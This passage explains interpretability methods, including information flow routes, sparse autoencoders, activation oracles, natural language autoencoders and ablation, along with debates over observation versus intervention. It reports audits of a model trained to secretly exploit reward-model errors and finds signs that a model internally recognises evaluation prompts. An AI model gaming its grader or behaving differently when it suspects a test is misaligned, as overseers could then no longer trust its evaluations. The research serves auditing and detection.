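The same arithmetic also works for the parts of an MLP or a head. An MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector, so a researcher can compute each neuron's contribution to the logit. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so a researcher can compute how much of head A's 3 points came from the token "Eiffel". The calculation treats the attention weights as constants, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to that token.

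### Following information back through the network

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses similar sums to trace a prediction back through all the layers. It treats the network as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one position, after an attention module or after an MLP. Each edge is an input to a node, such as a head's output from one earlier position, an MLP's output, or the stream carried over from the previous step.

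The researcher runs the network once and saves its activations. An algorithm then starts at the final node for the last token and scores the importance of each incoming edge. It keeps the edges that score above a chosen threshold, moves to the nodes they came from, and repeats until it reaches the input. The remaining edges form a small graph of the routes by which information reached the prediction.

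An edge is important if its vector is close to the sum that it contributes to. For a vector z that feeds into a node y,

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of an edge is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the edges into that node.

In the worked example, the final node is (7, 1). It receives (4, −1) from the MLP and (3, 2) from the stream before it. Both have a proximity of 3, so each has an importance of 0.5. One step back, the node (3, 2) is the sum of head A's (4, 1) and head B's (−1, 1). Their proximities are 3 and 0, so head A gets all the importance and the algorithm drops head B, even though head B moved the logit difference by 2 points towards "Rome". This happens because the method measures how much a vector contributes to the whole stream, which can differ from its effect on a particular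 choice between answers.

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with two circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching in GPT-2 small. In one task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the heads in the known circuit, but they also included several other heads for almost every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, which the patching study had also used for comparison. Patching finds the heads required for the original sentence but not for the comparison sentence, while the routes also include general-purpose heads required for both.

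In the other task, the model has to give a plausible end date, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The patching study had contrasted such sentences with ones in which the start year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important in both, which makes sense, since the model still has to avoid "00". When the start year ended in 00, the heads for comparing numbers became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the researcher's choice of template. The example supports this, but their own method also involves choices. They used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04 in different experiments, and researchers still need a contrast to find what is specific to a task.

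They also avoid interventions because patching works only for tasks where someone can write carefully matched pairs of prompts, and because every patch needs another run of the network. On the task with Mary and John, finding the routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method called ACDC took 8 minutes. Ferrando and Voita took the ACDC figure from its paper and didn't rerun the method, so their estimate that finding routes is about 100 times faster is approximate. Ferrando and colleagues add that finding routes avoids interference from self-repair, because it removes nothing from the network.

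The speed let Ferrando and Voita study ordinary text instead of templates. They traced routes through the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences from a web dataset. Which components were important depended strongly on whether a token began a word or continued one. Parts of speech such as prepositions and determiners each had a typical pattern of important components, while the patterns for nouns and verbs largely overlapped. Some components were active mainly on code or on text in other languages. An experiment on one sentence template can't support claims like these about a broad range of inputs. But the routes don't establish that any of these components is necessary, and their agreement with patching was found on only two tasks in small models.

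### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and MLPs are large units, and each may do many things at once, so more recent tracing methods often use smaller units. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers have used since 2025, use gradients to estimate how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributes to a particular output.

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from recorded activations. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a transformer trained on brain recordings, uses a common version:

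z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector x is a recorded activation, and b is a learned offset. W_enc turns x into a longer list of numbers, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, which gives z. W_dec rebuilds the activation from z as x̂, and training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. To find out what a feature responds to, a person or a language model reads the texts on which the feature is strongest.

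This training doesn't reward an autoencoder for finding the directions that later layers use. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that autoencoders trained on random transformers also produce features that look interpretable, and that automatic scores don't distinguish these features from those of a trained model. This can happen when a feature responds to a particular word, such as "bank", because a random network still passes on which word it received, so the description "active on the word *bank*" would be accurate. A researcher who wants to claim that a feature reflects something the model learned should therefore train a second autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model and show that it has no similar feature.

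Features can also miss a concept that the network has. An Anthropic audit described below studied a model that secretly exploits known errors in the system that grades its answers. An autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the model's tricks, but none for the idea that connected the tricks.

### Language models that describe activations

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a list of features that someone then has to interpret. Several newer methods instead use a language model to describe the activation in words.

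Activation oracles, which Anthropic published work on in 2025, are models trained to answer questions about a target model's activations. An oracle typically starts as a copy of the target. The researcher records some of the target's activations, adds them to the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens, and asks a question in ordinary English. Researchers train the oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions the target received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the recorded activation. Adding the activations changes the oracle's computation without affecting the target's.

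The researchers tested oracles on four tasks that required finding something a model had learned in extra training. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three. In one task, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers took activations from the point where the model's reply begins and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?"

An oracle can also infer things that the target model never inferred. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine these facts and output "Irish", which would misreport what the model had inferred even though the user is Irish.

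Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this problem in two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for a reader model with no extra training, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the reader on questions and answers, much as activation oracles do. Li and colleagues tested both methods on a benchmark from earlier papers, which contains factual questions such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the reader the original text and no activations.

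| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the control on average, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that the reader learned anything from the target's internals. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When the reconstruction used all the activations from a layer, a reader that saw only the reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. LIT may therefore have been, in effect, recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

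To separate the two sources of knowledge, they trained a target model on biographies of invented people and checked that it had learned their attributes. Readers that hadn't seen the biographies scored zero on every attribute. In the reverse experiment, the reader had been trained on the biographies and the target hadn't, so a faithful reader should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each answer. But many of the scores are well above what one guess in ten would give, which fits with readers reporting what they had learned in their own training.

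The secret-word task avoids much of this problem. The oracle was trained to read activations from the original model, before the target was trained on its secret word, so the oracle couldn't have learned the word in training. Unless hints in the conversation gave the word away, the oracle's answer came from the activations. Tests like this, in which the target has information that the oracle lacks, are much better evidence than questions about currencies.

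### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the question. One language model, the verbaliser, describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model. The researchers first train them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, then train the pair together with reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error.

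The fraction of variance explained measures how well the reconstructor recovers activations. It is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The fraction reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders for three Claude models. So a description of at most 500 tokens captures much of an activation, but far from all of it.

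This training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The verbaliser could in theory encode information in its wording that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. They also found many false statements in the descriptions. For example, a description might include the claim that a text mentions a particular Korean history book, when the text is about Korean historical records but never names the book. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects in this way.

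The method did help in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these errors from documents about an invented Oxford study. Automated investigators with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behavior even without access to its training data, and in some cases the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

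Li and colleagues' experiments complicate this success, because the verbaliser in the audit started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already held the Oxford study. The researchers acknowledge this and see the method as drawing out what the target knows. That may be enough for an auditor, because the knowledge was in the target's weights, but it is weaker evidence that the particular activation contained the concept. A verbaliser copied from the model before it read the documents would be a useful control.

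A description is also more credible when a different kind of reading agrees with it. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph showed the same thing, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 active before the tool returned its result. The two methods can make different mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second description from the same verbaliser would be.

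### Test prompts and real users

Everything so far assumes the researcher has chosen representative inputs. The convenient inputs are often benchmarks and safety tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6's internals on such prompts differ from those in normal use.

Researchers took transcripts from 16 evaluations and from actual use of Claude. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens of the model's response and generated a description for each. A separate grader then marked the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. It marked 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It marked more than 5% of the transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything suggesting it suspected a test.

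The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

These percentages can't be read as the share of conversations in which the model believes it is being tested. The rule that one description in 50 is enough is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and on a test about blackmail the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. The baseline for Claude Code is also imprecise, because 2 transcripts out of 50 could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. An evaluation just above 5% therefore isn't clearly different. Some descriptions counted as awareness because they included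 phrases like "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model, so it might have recognised the format by itself.

Even on the most sceptical reading, activations on many test prompts lead to different descriptions from activations on everyday requests. This matters for any observational study that relies on benchmarks. A researcher might train a probe for refusal on a standard set of harmful requests and pass every control above. But if the model processes those requests partly as a test, the probe may have learned to detect a state that real users' requests rarely produce. The researcher can check by running the same probe on real traffic or on rewritten versions of the requests.

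## The case for studying the undisturbed network

Researchers often leave a network alone for practical reasons. Tracing information flow routes, for example, is much faster than patching. There is also an argument that the undisturbed network is the better thing to study, and it has four premises:

1. An intervention shows how an altered network behaves, and researchers want to understand the unaltered one.
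2. The parts of a network interact, so editing one part can disturb processes that it has nothing to do with.
3. Other sciences learn a lot from correlations.
4. Interpretability research can aim to predict what a network will do on new inputs, which doesn't require a causal account of each part.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, argue for the last three and test the fourth on several hundred small transformers. (This is a different Li from the one who tested written descriptions of activations.)

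### What an altered network shows

The first premise is true by definition, but it does not establish how much the alteration matters. In the two-unit toy networks, setting b to 0 altered the network but still correctly showed how the output depends on b.

In general, an edited run shows something the network does in normal use if some ordinary input produces the same internal values. Otherwise, it may show a response that never occurs outside the experiment. This risk is a good reason to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones, but a weak reason to avoid every edit. Observation has a similar limit, because recordings on familiar inputs don't show what the network does on unfamiliar ones.

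### Side effects in gene editing

Li and colleagues use gene editing to illustrate how an edit can disturb unrelated processes. The tool CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of a cell's DNA at a chosen place, which can disable the gene there. In a screen, biologists disable a different gene in each of many cells, let the cells multiply, and then measure how common each edit is. If the cells with a particular edit die out, they probably needed the disabled gene.

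In 2018, Haapaniemi and colleagues reported that cutting the DNA could itself distort the screen's results. Cells with damaged DNA may stop dividing, and the protein p53 controls this response. In human retinal cells with working p53, the screen failed to identify genes already known to be essential, while cells whose edit had disabled p53 became more common. In cells without p53, the screen identified the essential genes as expected. The researchers concluded that cuts to any gene had triggered p53, which hid the effect of losing that gene.

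In *CRISPR screens are feasible in TP53 wild‐type cells* (2019), Brown, Mair and colleagues accept that cutting can trigger p53 but dispute that it spoils screens. In 517 screens of cancer cells, they found that essential genes stood out about equally well with and without working p53. Other laboratories' screens of the same retinal cells had also worked. Brown and colleagues suspect that cutting succeeded too rarely in the 2018 experiment, and recommend measuring how often it succeeds before starting a screen. *Reply to “CRISPR screens are feasible in TP53 wild‐type cells”* maintains that the response to DNA damage is still a confounding variable in every screen that cuts DNA.

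So edits can have side effects unrelated to the part a researcher meant to test. But biologists discovered this side effect by editing, when they ran the same screen in cells with and without p53, and they can control for it. *Double stranded DNA breaks and genome editing trigger loss of ribosomal protein RPS27A* reports that cutting DNA changes gene activity across the cell whatever the target, and suggests comparing edited cells with cells cut in a stretch of DNA that doesn't code for a protein. Those control cells have the damage without the loss of a gene.

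Editing a neural network can change the scale in layer normalisation or lead later components to compensate, even though the network has no damage response. To control for these effects, researchers can make another edit of the same size in a direction unrelated to the hypothesis. If both edits have the same effect, it probably comes from the disturbance.

### What correlations can do in other sciences

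Without editing anyone's genes, geneticists have linked inherited traits such as red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Li and colleagues ask why it should be easier to isolate mechanisms in a highly nonlinear neural network than in a cell.

The comparison with genetics supports observation less than it first appears to. Each parent passes on one of their two versions of each gene more or less at random, so a correlation between a gene and a trait is a little like the result of an experiment. Nothing randomizes the activations in a trained network this way. Training shapes them all together, so two of them may be correlated only because the same training produced both.

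Astronomers can't move a planet to see what happens, so they test their theories by predicting what they will observe, such as the date of an eclipse. Their success shows that observation can produce reliable knowledge, but not that researchers should rely on it when they can rerun the system as often as they like with any part changed.

### Prediction as a standard of understanding

The fourth premise concerns what counts as understanding a network. In the philosophy of science, realists think that the quarks and forces in a good theory really exist, while instrumentalists think that a theory only has to predict what people will observe. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They treat a pattern inside a network as a clue to the rule the network follows, and judge the clue by whether it predicts the network's answers on new inputs.

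Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field in a way that excludes this, because an explanation has to follow the causal steps from input to output without gaps. They contrast this with "statistically relevant" explanation, in which X explains Y whenever P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). By that weaker standard, shark attacks would explain ice cream sales, since both go up in hot weather. They also want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations, because two different procedures can give the same outputs.

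But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how it will behave with real users, so a reliable forecast would be enough. An engineer who wants to remove a bad behaviour has to know what causes it. Forecasts on new inputs are also a more demanding test than an ablation on the same prompts that suggested the explanation, because they can turn out wrong in ways the researcher didn't choose.

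### 270 networks trained on brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to read a string of brackets and answer True or False. Two rules gave the right answer on all the training strings. Under the equal-count rule, a string is True if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule adds a condition. Counting from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j in a string of length n, the rules are

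equal-count: o(n) = c(n)

nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `((()` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Test on unfamiliar strings |

The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), random starting weights, and the order of the training data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. The researchers then gave them 1,000 unfamiliar strings like `())(`, on which the rules disagree, and scored each network by how often it answered False. A network that follows the nested rule scores 100%, and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

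Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the rest were in between. Eighteen single-layer networks used a third rule, answering True whenever the first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have been using this rule on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the False ones wrong. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from an early stage of training. None of these differences could be seen in the networks' accuracy on familiar strings.

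The researchers used each network's attention on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at the third bracket in `())(`. Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers measured each head's attention from that marker to every bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to the violations from its attention to all the other positions. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

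Nearly all the networks with hierarchical heads had at least one of two types of these heads. A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to violations only when the last position is a violation, and otherwise attends more to non-violations. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

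No single-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified more than half of the unfamiliar strings as False. However, only 68% of the deeper networks that did so had a hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out networks. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen nested-rule network above a randomly chosen other network. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

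| What the forecast used | Randomly held-out networks | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen networks with the same number of layers, number of heads and weight decay, those training settings gave a better forecast than anything inside the network. The internals became useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, although the forecast still made many errors, with a score of 0.73. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, worked slightly better than hierarchical heads. The forecast's success is therefore only weak evidence that Li and colleagues understood what the heads do.

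### Removing the attention patterns

To test whether the networks needed these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to pay equal attention to all the earlier positions. A two-layer network can still apply the nested rule under this restriction. In the first layer, each position averages +1 for every opening bracket so far and −1 for every closing one, so a negative average marks a violation. In the second layer, the final marker averages these marks. If the result is above zero, the string contains a violation and the answer is False.

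When the researchers removed the patterns, networks with violation-detecting heads scored lower, meaning they followed the nested rule less, while networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicated the nested rule, even though these heads made networks follow it less. Neither effect changed direction when the researchers altered one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

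This result depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the heads. They sorted them by behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas their forecasts used behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the patterns tended to lower the scores for both types. So in the networks picked out by the forecast, attention tended to support the rule. The reversal appears in a group that could be identified only by running the unfamiliar strings.

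The ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often substantially changed the answers on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

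This is a serious problem for treating the result of one ablation as a general fact about a component. But it is also a reason to run ablations on more kinds of input, since only an ablation could have shown that the sign-matching heads worked against the rule.

### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turned statements into yes-or-no questions. The models had the same design, with six layers and about 19 million weights, and differed mainly in their random seeds. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the right output is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because "does" is both.

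The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" because the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main clause's auxiliary is "does". Li and colleagues searched the first three layers of each of the 79 models for a head that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 models.

The head was a less reliable sign here. Based on the published rates, about 45 of the 59 models with the head (76%) mostly followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without it (40%). Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and didn't affect their accuracy on familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such a case can exist, and don't claim that it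 is common.

A part of a network can predict a rule without helping to carry it out if the same training produced both. Doctors can predict a measles rash from small white spots inside the cheeks, but removing the spots wouldn't prevent the rash. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nested rule, or may help on familiar strings and malfunction on others.

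Together, the two experiments support forecasts about other networks from the same population. They don't show the mechanism of any particular network, since a hierarchical head can help, hinder or do nothing. They also don't show what an edit would do. Someone who removed the sign-matching patterns to weaken the nested rule would have strengthened it.

The method also requires many trained networks. Li and colleagues trained hundreds and checked them, finding that the head is right 96% of the time in one setting and 76% in the other. A company can't train 270 copies of its largest model. Its researchers could still find a suggestive attention pattern and guess what it means, but they wouldn't know how often such guesses are right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold for real models, and that single heads may be less informative in larger ones.

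### The case for intervening

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, defend interventions with an analogy. Suppose someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word. Likewise, a probe may be able to read a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't represent that concept.

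On one account, an activation must meet three conditions to represent a feature. It must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be possible for the network to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the other two, a researcher can edit the activation so that it carries the wrong information, and check whether the network behaves as if that information were true.

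Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. A later comparison of Othello models found that deeper models used the board state to predict moves, but shallow models did not.

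Researchers tested whether BERT uses clause boundaries when it makes a verb agree with its subject. In "The skater that the officers love smiles", the verb "smiles" has to agree with "skater", although "officers" is closer. The researchers trained probes to find the directions in activation space that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it. They then changed the activation at the position of the missing verb, either to wrongly mark the verb as inside the clause or to push it the other way. They treat it as evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries if the first edit increases agreement errors and the second reduces them, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to have opposite effects.

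Millière and Buckner are more cautious about simple ablation. Networks usually spread a feature over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many features, so disabling a neuron affects several things at once. They also require researchers to rule out that the behaviour changed merely because the network was disturbed. This is the same worry as in the gene-editing dispute, but they respond with more precise edits and controls, such as repeating the experiment on a network with random weights.

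Their argument is strong against anyone who infers from a probe that a network uses a concept. It is weaker against Li and colleagues, who don't claim that the heads they found implement the nested rule. Millière and Buckner also doubt that probes and attention patterns can rule out false hypotheses. They are often right when a researcher only describes recordings, but a prediction about unfamiliar inputs can clearly fail. If the networks with hierarchical heads had followed the equal-count rule, the hypothesis would have been wrong.

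### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, also judge interpretability by its predictions, but they use interventions to decide which activations to read. They tried to predict whether each of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers was correct on five tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction in a test called UnlearnHP.

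The researchers developed their predictors on familiar prompts and tested them on two altered versions of each task, with changes such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or adding typing errors. The right procedure stayed the same, but the model became less accurate. Rephrasing the sentences with names, for example, lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a predictor's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

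Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simple algorithm for the task. In the task with names, the algorithm finds whether the answer is the first or second name and then outputs that name. The researchers intervene on familiar prompts to find a subspace of the activations that carries the answer's position. To assess a new prompt, they copy the contents of the subspace from its run into runs on several other prompts that the model answered correctly.

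Suppose the model answers the new prompt, which is about Mary and John, with "Mary", the first name. One of the other prompts is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Tom". If the activation copied from the new prompt carries "first", the output should change to "Anna". The more often such predictions succeed, the more likely the model is to have computed the position properly and answered the new prompt correctly.

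Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered tasks and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the names were in another language, it scored 0.997, while the best score using the model's own confidence was 0.767.

This comparison mixes two differences, because counterfactual simulation reads different activations and uses them differently. Huang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by training an ordinary probe for correctness in the same way on three sets of activations: those that carry the algorithm's variables, those from the last token of the prompt, and what remains after the algorithm's variables are removed. Each figure below is the average score on the two altered versions of a task.

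| Task | Variables in the algorithm | Last token of the prompt | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Sentences with names | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Recalling facts | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Exam questions | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The probe that used activations chosen by intervention predicted better than the last-token probe on three tasks and tied with it on the other two. On familiar prompts, the two had tied on four of the five tasks, including price ranges and facts. A researcher who compared their accuracy only on familiar prompts would have had no reason to prefer the probe that later did better.

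Causal methods didn't always do better. On one altered version of UnlearnHP, the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931, while a version of counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. Huang and colleagues also say that causal methods didn't outperform confidence on the exam questions, probably because subjects as different as law and algebra share little beyond the multiple-choice format. Some early activations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, which could happen if the model computes them easily even when it answers incorrectly. Counterfactual simulation also takes several extra runs per prediction and needs a task with a known algorithm.

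### Whether the two studies conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that a feature can reliably signal a model's behaviour only if the model uses it. The sign-matching heads and the unused heads in the question models are counterexamples to this as a general rule, although the latter were only moderately reliable.

The experimental results are compatible because the studies predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many networks to predict which rule each one follows, while Huang and colleagues predict which of a single network's answers are right. When comparing networks, an unused head can help predict the rule, because differences in training may produce both. Within a single network, the training is the same for every prompt, so it can't explain why one answer is right and another is wrong.

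Within one network, an unused activation could still predict whether the answer is correct if something earlier affects both. But changing the inputs can break that connection without changing the network's procedure. This would explain why the probes on unused activations did relatively badly on altered prompts. The forecasts of Li and colleagues also got worse under new training settings, which changed what had connected the heads to the rule.

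Li and colleagues show that a useful predictor need not be a cause. They didn't compare their attention patterns with features chosen by intervention, so we can't conclude from their results that observation finds better predictors. Huang and colleagues show that knowing the cause can help researchers find a predictor that works on new inputs. Once researchers have used interventions to find the right activations, they can read them with a probe in unedited runs.

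### A microprocessor as a test case

One way to compare the methods is to try them on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They had an exact simulation of the chip, a complete map of its connections, and the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

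They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 186 were necessary for only one. Even those 186 belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start, but not what those transistors did.

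Recordings were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of the examples they displayed controlled brightness directly. They also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It found some real connections, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed how the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, affected other storage. A further analysis reduced the recordings to six patterns and found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

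A chip designed by engineers differs from a trained network in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly even to brains. But the mistakes in the example don't depend on those differences. A researcher could just as easily mislabel an attention head by naming it after the one task that fails without it, or after a property that its activations happen to follow. Testing more games would have exposed many of the wrong labels on the chip, because a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among three games may well be needed for a fourth.

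Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they could also have controlled which instructions the chip was running. If the chip had been repeating a single addition, for example, damage to the adding circuit would have been easier to recognise. It would also have helped to know what to look for, because someone who already knows that processors contain adders can search the wiring for one and test whether it adds.

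## Removing a component by ablation

Jonas and Kording disabled transistors by forcing them to stay on. Forcing them off would also have disabled them, and might have produced a different list of necessary transistors. Researchers face the same choice when they ablate part of a neural network, because the later layers need some number in place of the removed activation.

To run an ablation, a researcher chooses the component (a neuron, a head or a whole layer), the value to put in its place, the inputs, and a measure of the output such as the logit difference. She runs the network normally on every input, then again with the replacement, and compares the results. If the logit difference averages 3.0 normally and 0.5 with a head ablated, the ablation has an effect of 2.5 on those inputs.

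### Five replacement values

Let h(x) be the component's activation on input x.

| Ablation | Value that replaces h(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[h(X)], the average activation over a stated set of inputs |
| Resample | h(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from that set |
| Noise | h(x) + ε, where ε is a random number or vector, usually from a normal distribution |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that changes the output least on average |

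In symbols, a* = argmin_a E[L(f(X; a), f(X))]. Here f(x) is the network's normal output, f(x; a) is its output with h set to a, and L measures how much the two differ.

Noise ablation usually lets some information about the input through, because the replacement still contains h(x). The other four remove all the information in h(x), since their replacements don't depend on the current input.

Suppose a network computes y = 3u + h − 5, and h always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, with an average of 5. Zero-ablating h lowers y by about 5, while mean-ablating it changes y by at most 0.1. Both results are correct, because the network needs a value near 5 in that place, but h carries almost no information about the input.

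In another network, h is −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half, and y = |h|, so y is always 1. Mean ablation sets h to 0, a value it never takes in ordinary operation, and y falls to 0. Resampling can change the sign of h but not its size, and y depends only on the size, so y stays at 1.

Each replacement tests something different. Zero ablation tests what happens without any of the component's output, including any part that is the same for every input. Mean ablation keeps the average output and removes the variation around it, which may put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches. Resampling tests whether the network's output depends on the component having the right value for this particular input. A claim that a head "has no effect when ablated" is therefore incomplete without the type of replacement used.

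### Separating lost information from damage

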